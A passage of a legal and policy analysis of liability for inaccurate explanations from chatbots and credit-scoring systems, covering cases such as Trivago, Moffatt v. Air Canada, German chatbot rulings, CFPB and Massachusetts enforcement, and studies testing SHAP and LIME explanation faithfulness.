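In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a company's false statement to a customer was a misleading practice, even though the error was unintentional and affected only one person. A Hungarian cable company had given the customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, so he cancelled his contract on the wrong day and had to pay extra. The court held that it didn't matter that he could have found the correct date himself. A chatbot's inaccurate explanation to a single applicant could therefore also be a misleading practice.

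Article 12 lets courts and authorities require a trader to produce evidence that its factual claims are accurate, if this seems appropriate given the interests involved. They can treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. This partly makes up for a gap in data protection law, which gives people no clear right to check the explanation they receive. A court could order the lender to show that income was the reason for the refusal, but the lender's own formula would show that two other factors mattered more. The applicant cannot demand this evidence directly and must persuade a court or an authority to ask for it.

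### Rankings and omissions

Under Article 7, a trader can also mislead by leaving out material information or presenting it unclearly. Since May 2022 the directive has contained two rules on rankings. A service that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must describe the main parameters of its ranking and their relative importance, on a page that users can easily reach from the results. The directive's blacklist also bans search results that do not clearly disclose advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher position.

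The definition of ranking applies whatever technology presents the products, so a chatbot that compares vacuum cleaners from several shops probably falls under these rules. They don't cover a shop that recommends only its own stock, and general search engines have separate ranking duties. The first rule requires only a general description, so Article 6 is more relevant if the chatbot gives a customer a false reason for a particular recommendation.

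### The United Kingdom's 2024 Act

In April 2025 the UK replaced its version of these rules with Part 4 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act covers false or misleading information about a product, a trader or any other matter relevant to a transactional decision. It does not limit the subjects to a fixed list, so a claimant does not need to argue that a system's reasons count as a "motive" or a product "characteristic". The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide without going to court that a firm has broken the rules, and can fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The authority's March 2026 guidance on AI agents treats a business as responsible for what its agent does, even if another company supplied the agent.

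### Deception and substantiation in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes something as material if it affects the consumer's conduct or decision about a product or service.

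The FTC does not have to prove that the firm intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. It presumes that express claims are material. A literally true sentence can still be deceptive if it would give reasonable consumers a false impression, which weakens the lender's argument that income was an input to the score.

A separate doctrine, substantiation, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on factors such as the type of claim, the cost of testing it and the harm if it is wrong. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, the advertiser must have at least that much. A company that advertised "our AI tells you exactly why it decided" would therefore need evidence, before the campaign began, that the explanations matched how the system actually made its decisions, and a customer satisfaction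 survey would not be enough.

Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, although many state laws give them a similar claim. The FTC also has no authority over banks, but the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 bans deceptive practices by banks and other providers of consumer finance.

Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, writes that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and cites FTC actions over claims about what AI products could do. But firms usually settle such cases. According to TechFreedom (2026), none of the FTC's consumer protection cases involving AI appears to have led to a decision on the merits, even from the agency's own administrative judge. The most instructive judgments on misdescribing an algorithm come from Australia.

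### Trivago's "best price"

Trivago runs a website that compares hotel prices from many booking sites. In Australian television advertisements, it promised that users could easily "find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the site displayed one offer in large green type with white space around it, and showed other offers in smaller type or behind a button. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Trivago over its conduct from December 2016 to September 2019.

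In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia held that "best price" meant the cheapest price, because the advertisements referred to comparing prices "for the exact same room". The judge also found that the layout would lead consumers to believe the green offer was the cheapest or had some other quality that made it more attractive than the rest. Implying that the offer had some other attractive quality was in effect an explanation of why the site had put it first.

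In reality, booking sites bid the amount they would pay Trivago each time a user clicked on their offer. An algorithm scored every offer using several inputs, including the room price and this payment, and displayed the highest-scoring offer in green. Offers with payments below a minimum did not appear, even if they were cheaper.

Each side called a computer scientist, and the two analysed data from three dates and four cities. They agreed that the green offer was more expensive than another offer in 66.8% of listings, though in 63.1% of listings it was either the cheapest or within 1% of the cheapest. In 95.9% of the cases where it was not the cheapest, the site behind it was paying more per click than the site with the cheapest offer. The algorithm used no information about free breakfast, free cancellation or any other quality of the offer apart from its price.

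The experts disagreed sharply about how much the payment mattered:

| Input to the algorithm | Relative importance, ACCC's expert | Relative importance, Trivago's expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment per click | 52.9% to 59.2% | 33.8% to 44.8% |
| Room price | 0.7% to 1.0% | 45.5% to 60.0% |
| Adjustment applied to the payment | 8.7% to 18.3% | 4.0% to 13.3% |

Neither expert had miscalculated. The ACCC's expert measured which differences between the offers best accounted for the winner, while Trivago's expert measured how the winner would change if the inputs changed. Price weighed so heavily in the score that serious contenders had almost identical prices, so differences in payment determined which one won. Trivago's expert compared this to apartments in his neighbourhood, which all cost about the same because nobody visits an overpriced one. A study of which apartments people rent might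 find that natural light matters and price does not, even though renters had already ruled out the others because of their price.

The judge did not choose between the methods, because they addressed different questions and both could help. Even in the analysis by Trivago's own expert, the payment was the second most important factor. Trivago could have used that analysis to defend telling users that price came first and payments a close second, but no method in evidence supported a message that left the payments out. The case is a useful precedent for disputes about AI explanations, where two competent methods can also rank the same factors differently.

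### Explanations that did not help Trivago

Trivago published explanations of its ranking. From October 2017, users who hovered over an information button saw a list of factors that ended with "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites we cover". From October 2018, a linked page gave a longer explanation, which again put the payments last and suggested that factors other than price made offers "attractive and relevant to you".

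The judge called the pop-up text opaque. It did not state that the compensation went to Trivago or make clear how much it affected the choice of the green offer. Many users would never have seen the text. He thought the linked page downplayed the payments and might reinforce the impression that a more expensive green offer had some other advantage.

Although these explanations named a real factor, they failed because they gave a false idea of its importance. However, the court based the violation on the message of Trivago's advertisements and layout, not on the explanations, which were too obscure and too well hidden to correct that message.

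In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal. Trivago had argued that users would take the green offer as its opinion about the best deal. The three judges rejected this argument because users of a search engine expect an objective assessment and know that no human is choosing the results. A court could reject the same argument from a firm that described its chatbot's explanations as opinions.

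The appeal judges also rejected Trivago's argument that the ACCC had to prove that payments were the primary reason for its selections. The ACCC only had to show that the green offer was often neither the cheapest nor better in some other way, and it had in any case shown that the algorithm gave payments significant weight. This makes enforcement easier, because a regulator can prove that an explanation is misleading without establishing the exact ranking of every factor.

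Trivago hurt its case by calling none of its employees as witnesses and not giving its own expert everything he needed for a full analysis. It claimed that one input measured the quality of a booking site's web page, but the judge refused to accept this without evidence from someone who knew how Trivago calculated that input.

### The A$44.7 million penalty

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed up to A$15 million. Users had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest, and the judge estimated that consumers had overpaid by about A$30 million after allowing for cancellations. Trivago had earned at least A$53 million more than it would have if those users had clicked on the cheapest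 offers.

Trivago pointed out that its profit margin was 3.25%, which would make its profit on that extra revenue only about A$1.7 million. The judge considered the revenue relevant too, and thought that a penalty of A$15 million would look like an acceptable cost of doing business. He attributed A$30.6 million of the total penalty to the first 17 months, when Trivago was running the "best price" advertisements. He also banned Trivago for five years from repeating its claim about the green offers when that claim was untrue.

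The judge found that Trivago had designed its site and algorithm intentionally, but did not need to decide whether it had meant to mislead anyone. A firm whose chatbot accidentally gives false reasons could still be liable under the same law, but would have a good argument for a smaller penalty. Loss would also be harder to calculate than in *Trivago*, where the judge could subtract one room price from another. No similar subtraction is possible for an applicant who believed the wrong reason for a refusal.

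### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price and applied for a refund within days, but Air Canada refused.

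In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must prove five things: the firm owed them a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, they reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all five. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another.

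Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member called this a remarkable submission because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

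The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning about responsibility is hard to fault. The chatbot's answer to the refused loan applicant was misleading, and a lender that never compared such answers with its scores was probably careless. The applicant also had good reason to rely on the answer, with no other page to consult. Loss would be harder to prove than it was for Moffatt, who could show what the flights should have cost. The applicant would have to put a figure on the harm from getting a loan a year late, and prove that knowing the true reason for the refusal would have brought the loan sooner.

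### German rulings on invented answers

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm applied German unfair competition law, which implements the EU directive, to a claim that a chatbot had made up. The chatbot, on the website of Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, told users that the company's two managing directors were medical specialists. According to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that brought the case, the website had never said this about them. It had advertised specialist titles only for some other doctors, including former employees.

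Aesthetify denied responsibility for the chatbot's statements, but the court attributed them to the company as its own conduct (Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*). The court also rejected the idea that the chatbot was a third party and considered its training data irrelevant, according to DLA Piper's (2026) comparison with the Air Canada case. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*).

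Two weeks later, a regional court in Munich granted an interim order against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for companies that merely host or find other people's material (Gesetze Bayern (2026)). Google had unsuccessfully argued that users generally understand that AI answers may contain inaccuracies, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026).

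An American court gave such warnings more weight in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could make mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim.

The Munich and Georgia cases concerned harm to reputation, so they don't establish how consumer law treats a warning. *Trivago* is a better guide, because the judge asked whether the correction was prominent and clear enough to dispel the false impression. An applicant cannot learn from "AI can make mistakes" that the stated reason for a refusal may have nothing to do with the real one.

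These cases make it difficult for a firm to blame its chatbot. But outsiders could check all the statements in them, for example by reading the fare policy or looking up a doctor's qualifications. An applicant cannot look up why a scoring system refused a loan, so proving the explanation false will probably be harder than establishing who is responsible for it.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

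In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to AI and when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC responded on 1 July 2026 with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It approved the proposal by two votes to none, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The public could comment until 31 July. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

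The FTC's proposal assumes that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate outputs. The FTC thinks a company is likely to deceive consumers if it steers its system towards another goal without telling them. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists examples that include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics. A company can reduce the risk by disclosing its aims, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* stresses that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so fine print in the terms of service is not enough.

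The proposal targets hidden goals rather than explanations, but it would fit the vacuum cleaner example well. The shop steers its recommendations towards profit and tells customers they are based on suction. The proposal fits the lender less well, because the lender's chatbot has no hidden goal and gives the wrong reason by mistake. The FTC would have to rely on the ordinary test for deception in that case.

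The FTC argues that complying with a state law is no defence to a charge of deception, and that federal law probably overrides any state law that would force a company to deceive its customers. It is concerned that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could push developers to distort accurate outputs to avoid uneven results between groups, and it names Colorado's revised AI act as a law that might have this effect.

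State Attorneys General (2026) agreed in their comments that consumers value accurate outputs, but disputed much of the rest. They argued that AI models are already biased, so removing unlawful bias does not corrupt a neutral answer, and that state and federal law can regulate AI side by side. TechFreedom had warned in March that the FTC could not summarise settled law on AI, as its 1983 statement had done for deception, because courts had not yet made any. TechFreedom thought the FTC could at most offer guidance on how it believes existing principles apply.

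Even if the courts accepted the FTC's argument about discrimination laws, the argument would be hard to extend to state rules on accurate explanations. Colorado's draft rule would require a deployer to state accurately why its system influenced a decision. A deployer could comply without changing the system's output. One that gave consumers a false reason could be violating both the state rule and Section 5.

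## What regulators have done about inaccurate reasons

Regulators have acted against lenders that never tested whether their stated reasons were accurate, that allegedly chose substitute reasons from an incomplete menu, or that gave customers only general reasons. No regulator in the cases below proved an AI model's explanation unfaithful by comparing it with the model. The cases are few and mostly concern credit. In every case that led to a payment, the company settled or accepted the fine, so no judge tested the evidence.

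### Auto lenders that had not tested their reasons

The CFPB's January 2025 *Supervisory Highlights* describes examinations of auto lenders that used AI scoring models, some with more than a thousand variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to make sure their refusal notices complied with the law, including in how they selected reasons for refusals based on a model's score. The lenders had also not validated that their selection process "produced accurate results".

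These are examiners' findings, and no court has reviewed them. The CFPB does not name the lenders, and it generally writes in the plural even if a finding concerns a single company. The examiners objected that the lenders were sending out reasons without having checked the process that chose them. They did not report that any particular notice was false. A regulator can establish that a lender did not check fairly easily, by asking for the test records, whereas proving a reason false requires working out what the model did.

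Mistakes in selecting reasons are more likely when a model uses many variables. Suppose the hypothetical lender replaced its single count of recent credit applications with ten overlapping variables, such as applications in the past month and in the past quarter. The refused applicant loses 4 points on each compared with the typical approved applicant, so the total is still 40. Software that ranks the variables one at a time would put the new address first (30 points) and income second (20). A notice giving the top two reasons would omit recent credit applications, the largest factor. Software that added up related variables before ranking them would avoid this, but somebody has to decide which variables are related.

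The CFPB cited its 2022 circular, which it had not yet withdrawn, and repeated that lenders must be able to validate after-the-fact explanation methods. Its examiners directed the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work. The examiners were still reviewing those reports when the CFPB published its findings.

### Federal supervision in 2026

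That review may never have been completed. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* states that the agency closed 76% of its supervisory actions, nearly 1,500 in all, and most of its open examinations. Because the auto lenders are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether the lenders' cases were among those closed.

Examinations have resumed on a much smaller scale. In January 2026 the CFPB expected to carry out fewer than 70 that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews* (2026). It averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from fiscal 2020 to 2024, though that category may be broader than examinations. Examiners no longer visit companies, but they can still test a scoring model remotely if the lender supplies the model and the data. They are less likely to hear about a workaround that only the lender's staff know about.

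In an internal email in April 2025, Mark Paoletta, the CFPB's chief legal officer, had already shifted the agency's focus towards banks with more than $10 billion in assets and away from other financial companies. Many auto loans come from finance companies that are not banks, so the agency may no longer monitor some of the lenders most like those in the 2025 findings. Paoletta became acting director in August 2026 (Berry's *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* (2026)). The agency still has staff who could do this work, partly because a federal judge paused mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026)).

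The legal basis for the finding on notices has survived better than the supervision. In the same 2025 publication, examiners criticised lenders for not looking for less discriminatory models. That criticism relied largely on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on a protected group, even unintentionally. CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page records a final rule of April 2026 stating that ECOA does not recognise such liability. The duty to give accurate reasons never depended on that theory, so an examiner could make the same finding about unvalidated notices today.

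The CFPB removed supervisory reports from its website in June 2026, according to Berry's *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (2026), so lenders may find it harder to learn what earlier examiners expected. Other authorities can still act, including the Federal Trade Commission for many nonbank lenders. Bloomberg Government reported that the federal banking regulators were also cutting back their examinations, which makes the states more important.

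### The drop-down menu at Earnest

Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations in July 2025. The state Attorney General's Office set out its allegations in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that took the place of a lawsuit. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their education, including school rank, degree type and the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. When employees refused an application manually, they could choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. According to the attorney general, various versions of the menu lacked some of the education factors, even though these could lower a score or lead to a refusal. If the real reason was not on the menu, the employee chose a different reason from it.

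Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, the application went to an employee, who had to determine why the scoring model had refused it. The attorney general alleged that these employees had no insight into the scoring model's decision.

If an applicant lost points because many former students of her college had defaulted, but the employee selected "insufficient income" as the closest reason on the menu, she would not learn that her college had counted against her. The attorney general separately alleged that the Cohort Default Rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, so a substitute reason could have hidden the factor that an applicant had most cause to challenge.

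If the allegations are right, a lender that understands its model can still send false notices because of a badly designed form. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard with variables and weights that people had selected, much like the hypothetical lender's formula, so Earnest could presumably have read the reasons directly from it.

The attorney general argued that choosing alternative reasons for the notices violated ECOA and Regulation B, and through them the state's consumer protection act. The attorney general also argued that giving applicants inaccurate reasons was itself an unfair and deceptive practice under the state act, because it kept them from understanding their own creditworthiness. This second argument could also matter outside lending, but Earnest settled, so no court ruled on it.

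The settlement also gives little indication of how much a lender would pay for false reasons alone. The $2.5 million covered the notices along with alleged discrimination, a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, and poor control over employees' discretion. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) focuses mostly on discrimination and mentions the notices only briefly.

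Earnest's promises about future notices go further than the CFPB's examiners required of the auto lenders. The examiners wanted lenders to validate the method that selected the reasons. Earnest must also be able to validate each reason on every notice and have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions. A method that gives accurate reasons to 95 applicants in 100 might satisfy the examiners, but the other five would still get false notices, and Earnest's system is supposed to make those errors detectable.

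Earnest must keep records of the inputs for each application, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, and the parameters and dates of use of each model. It must also document its algorithmic decisions and keep that documentation for four years. With these records, an investigator could in principle rerun an old application and compare the result with the notice. Earnest must also review its own compliance, correct any faults and report to the attorney general, then send annual reports for three more years. The state can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts consumers. The agreement does not stop other authorities or individual applicants from bringing their own claims.

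### False reasons that people chose to give

A much clearer case of false reasons involved explanations from bank employees rather than an AI. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million over its treatment of credit card applicants whom staff identified as Armenian American, often from surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan". According to the order, employees refused some of them because of their apparent origin and gave false reasons to hide it. Citibank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

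Supervisors had told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines, which suggests they knew it would look improper. Investigators in such a case can question people who know the real reason. Employees at Earnest would also have known when they were choosing a substitute reason. But if an after-the-fact explanation method misranks the factors in a model, there may be no such witness, because everyone at the lender believes the notice.

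### Unexplained card refusals in Berlin and Hamburg

German data protection authorities have fined two companies over automated refusals of credit card applications. The authorities found a violation in each case, and both companies accepted the fines. The authorities did not name the companies in their reports.

*Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of Berlin's data protection commissioner, describes a €300,000 fine against a bank. The bank's software had rejected a man's application based on his income, occupation and identity, as well as information from external sources. He had a good credit score and a regular high income, so he doubted the result and asked for an explanation. The bank described its scoring only in general terms and would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk.

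The Berlin data protection authority (BlnBDI) found that the bank had breached the GDPR's transparency principle, the right to meaningful information and the safeguards for automated decisions. It held that a bank must tell the customer the decisive reasons for a refusal, including the data it used, the factors in the decision, and the criteria as they applied to that person. This ruling came more than a year before the Court of Justice confirmed a right to an explanation of the individual decision. BlnBDI set a higher fine because the bank had a high turnover and had deliberately designed its application and information process this way, but gave it credit for admitting the breach and beginning to change its procedures.

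Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) imposed a larger fine of €492,000 on a financial company that did not properly explain its refusals to several customers with good credit, according to its press release *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, adds that the company's answers were too general for the customers to follow the decisions. The company should have explained the system's criteria when it collected their data and, on request, the decisive factors in each case. HmbBfDI reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its process.

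In both cases the company's explanation was too vague, and in the Berlin case the bank also refused outright to give the man its reasons. Neither authority fined a company for stating a false reason, although a duty to give the decisive reasons would seem to prohibit false ones.

In Hamburg, the company worked out new wording for its refusals with the authority, HmbBfDI. HmbBfDI says the wording was meant to let applicants understand the decisions and to protect the company's legitimate secrets. Text can meet both aims without matching how the model makes decisions. The authority may well have checked for a match too. But a company that has just paid a fine for being vague has a strong incentive to sound specific, and a specific reason is easier to get wrong.

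The people who complained in both cities had good credit and, like CK in Vienna, had grounds for suspicion. People who receive a plausible false reason seldom have such grounds, so an authority that relies on complaints will mostly see explanations that are missing, vague or obviously inconsistent with the facts. The small number of cases about false reasons is therefore weak evidence that false reasons are rare.

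In 2019, customers alleged that Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than men. New York's Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the bank's customer service and transparency. The bank could identify the factors behind each decision in the complaints the department examined, but customers had difficulty getting this information from the company, and it emerged only through the department's investigation.

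### Settlements over claims about AI accuracy

Two further cases concern companies' claims about the accuracy of their AI products. They suggest how a regulator might treat a company that advertised faithful explanations, though neither case is about explanations of individual decisions.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such measures, it would either disclose what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor assess them.

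That remedy would suit claims about explanations well. The Pieces figure depended on which errors counted as "severe", and a claim that explanations are "99% faithful" would depend even more on how "faithful" was defined. The hypothetical lender's chatbot would score perfectly if a faithful explanation only had to name a factor the system used, but would fail if the explanation had to name the largest factor. A customer who saw only the percentage could not tell which test the lender had used.

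In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Workado, alleging that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than chance. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, from August 2025, imposed no fine but requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for claims about how well its detection products work, and to notify customers about the case.

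The complaint also covered Workado's claim to customers that it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to work effectively only on academic writing. Customers could discover the poor accuracy by trying the tool on texts of known origin, but they could not check the training data, just as a refused applicant cannot check a model's reasons.

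## Experiments on explanations of scoring models

Researchers have compared explanations with the scoring models behind them, which no regulator in the cases above did. On complex credit models, one popular family of explanation tools did little better than naming factors at random. Better tools can still give different main reasons for the same refusal, partly because the reasons depend on which successful applicant each tool uses for comparison.

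### How the Shapley method divides up a refusal

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes the two steps a lender needs to produce a refusal notice. The lender first identifies the factors that drove the model's prediction, then translates them into wording for the applicant. Most experiments concern the first step.

The Shapley method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a credit score, it starts with a reference applicant and replaces that person's facts, one at a time, with those of the refused applicant. It records how much each replacement changes the score, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes for each factor.

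The reference is the hypothetical lender's typical approved applicant, who scores 680. Switching to the refused applicant's income lowers the score to 660, then adding the three recent credit applications lowers it to 620, and adding the new address lowers it to 590. The factors therefore contribute drops of 20, 40 and 30 points. These figures are the same in all six possible orders because the lender's formula is a plain sum.

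The order matters when factors interact. Suppose the lender also deducted 30 points from anyone who had both a new address and at least three recent applications. This extra deduction would appear only when the second of the two was switched in. That would be the address in half of the orders and the applications in the other half, so each factor would get 15 of the 30 points. Applications would then account for 55 points and the address for 45.

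The number of calculations doubles with each added factor. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, sorted credit data into six groups and needed 64 model evaluations for each reference applicant. An exact calculation is impractical with hundreds of separate factors, so software estimates the result from a sample. As a result, two runs on the same refusal can produce different reasons, as in the example from Martens and colleagues.

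### Choosing the reference applicant

Different reference applicants can put different factors first, even with a formula as simple as the hypothetical lender's:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Applications | Address | Leading reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 thousand, one application, settled | 680 | 20 | 40 | 30 | Applications |
| 50 thousand, two applications, settled | 660 | 20 | 20 | 30 | Address |
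| 70 thousand, two applications, settled | 700 | 60 | 20 | 30 | Income |

Every row is arithmetically correct. In the last one, the chatbot's "your income was too low" even names the largest factor.

US law leaves much of this choice to the lender. Blattner and colleagues note that the CFPB's commentary suggests two comparisons but also allows other methods that give substantially similar results. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley procedure for refusal notices, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure permits several references, but the researchers' illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for each factor.

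*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examined that procedure and argued for a reference close to the pass mark. A refusal notice is supposed to show applicants where they fell short of approval, but a comparison with an excellent customer mostly shows how they differ from that customer. This argument is convincing, and it would count against using the high earner in the table.

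The leading reason given for a refusal can depend heavily on which successful applicants are used for comparison, even if all of them only just passed. Sudjianto and Burakov trained a model on simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. When they chose these people for their similarity to the applicant instead of at random, the leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants.

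One applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit on revolving accounts such as credit cards. The randomly chosen people also used 53% on average, so credit use counted for almost nothing and late payments were the leading reason. The similar people had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their credit, so credit use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, and the 32% comes from artificial data. But neither the model nor the applicant's record had changed, and both comparison groups seem defensible.

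### How counterfactuals differ

A counterfactual shows only what would bring the refused applicant up to the pass mark, so it does not require a reference applicant. For example, having two recent applications instead of three would not be enough for the hypothetical applicant, because the score would be only 610.

Some methods for finding counterfactuals make a change gradually larger until the model approves the applicant. Others look for a group of approved people whom the applicant could realistically come to resemble. The better methods exclude impossible changes, such as having a shorter credit history next year.

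Shapley reasons and counterfactuals can point to different factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

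Testing one change at a time can also mislead. If a lender deducts points when either of two facts is unfavourable, and both are, making only one favourable leaves the score unchanged. Neither fact would then appear to matter, although together they caused the deduction.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school tested commercial explanation tools on real credit records. They first published the results in April 2022 and updated them in July 2023, when they knew of no other independent public evaluation of this kind. The tools may have changed since then, and the data came from Americans who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012.

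The researchers trained four models to predict credit card default. A logistic regression, which combines weighted factors much as the hypothetical lender's formula does, and a small neural network each used 44 variables. A larger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, each used 652. The researchers selected 3,000 people whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as rejected. Tools from five companies, along with four open-source versions, chose four variables to explain each rejection.

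All the tools used either SHAP, the Shapley software, or LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. Nobody knew the true reasons for the rejections, so Blattner and colleagues measured fidelity indirectly, in two ways:

- **Neighbours.** They found another applicant who closely resembled the rejected one on the four named variables. If the model accepted this neighbour, something other than those variables must have mattered.
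- **Changes.** They changed the four variables in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell.

They also ran both tests on four randomly chosen variables. The table shows averages for each type of tool, with changes in percentage points.

| Source of the four reasons | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Change in predicted risk, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression |
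| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, only variables that raised the risk | 4% | −4 | 9% | −7 |
| LIME | 28% | +1 | 18% | −12 |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 |

On the complex models, LIME's reasons were only slightly better than random ones in the first test. In the second test, "improving" the variables it named slightly raised the average applicant's predicted risk. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, possibly because it relies on a simple linear approximation.

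Two further SHAP tools ranked variables by the size of their effect, whether they raised or lowered the risk. SHAP tools that counted only variables that raised the risk performed better on the complex models. This small difference in software settings could cause a tool to list one of the applicant's greatest strengths as a reason for rejection.

The two tests have different weaknesses. A variable that the model ignores could do well in the neighbour test if it is closely correlated with one the model uses, although changing it would have no effect in the second test. In the second test, changing the variables named in the best tool's four reasons got only 15% of applicants accepted by a complex model, because such models spread their weight over hundreds of variables. Good results show that a tool did better than chance but do not show that it found the principal reasons. The study also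 did not test how lenders turn variables into the wording of a notice, which was the step at issue in the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations about Earnest's drop-down menu.

The researchers also asked companies for changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year, then ran the changed applications through the models. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested eight changes per applicant on average, and 80% of applicants passed. For XGBoost, they suggested 62, and only 36% passed. One company got 98% of applicants past XGBoost, but it suggested an average of 235 changes each, too many for almost anyone to make. Many applicants started far from the threshold, which made the task harder.

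Depending on the model, the suggested changes for between a quarter and just over a third of applicants involved none of the variables that the same company had given as reasons for the rejection. An accurate list of reasons may therefore be poor advice on how to get accepted.

### When methods disagree

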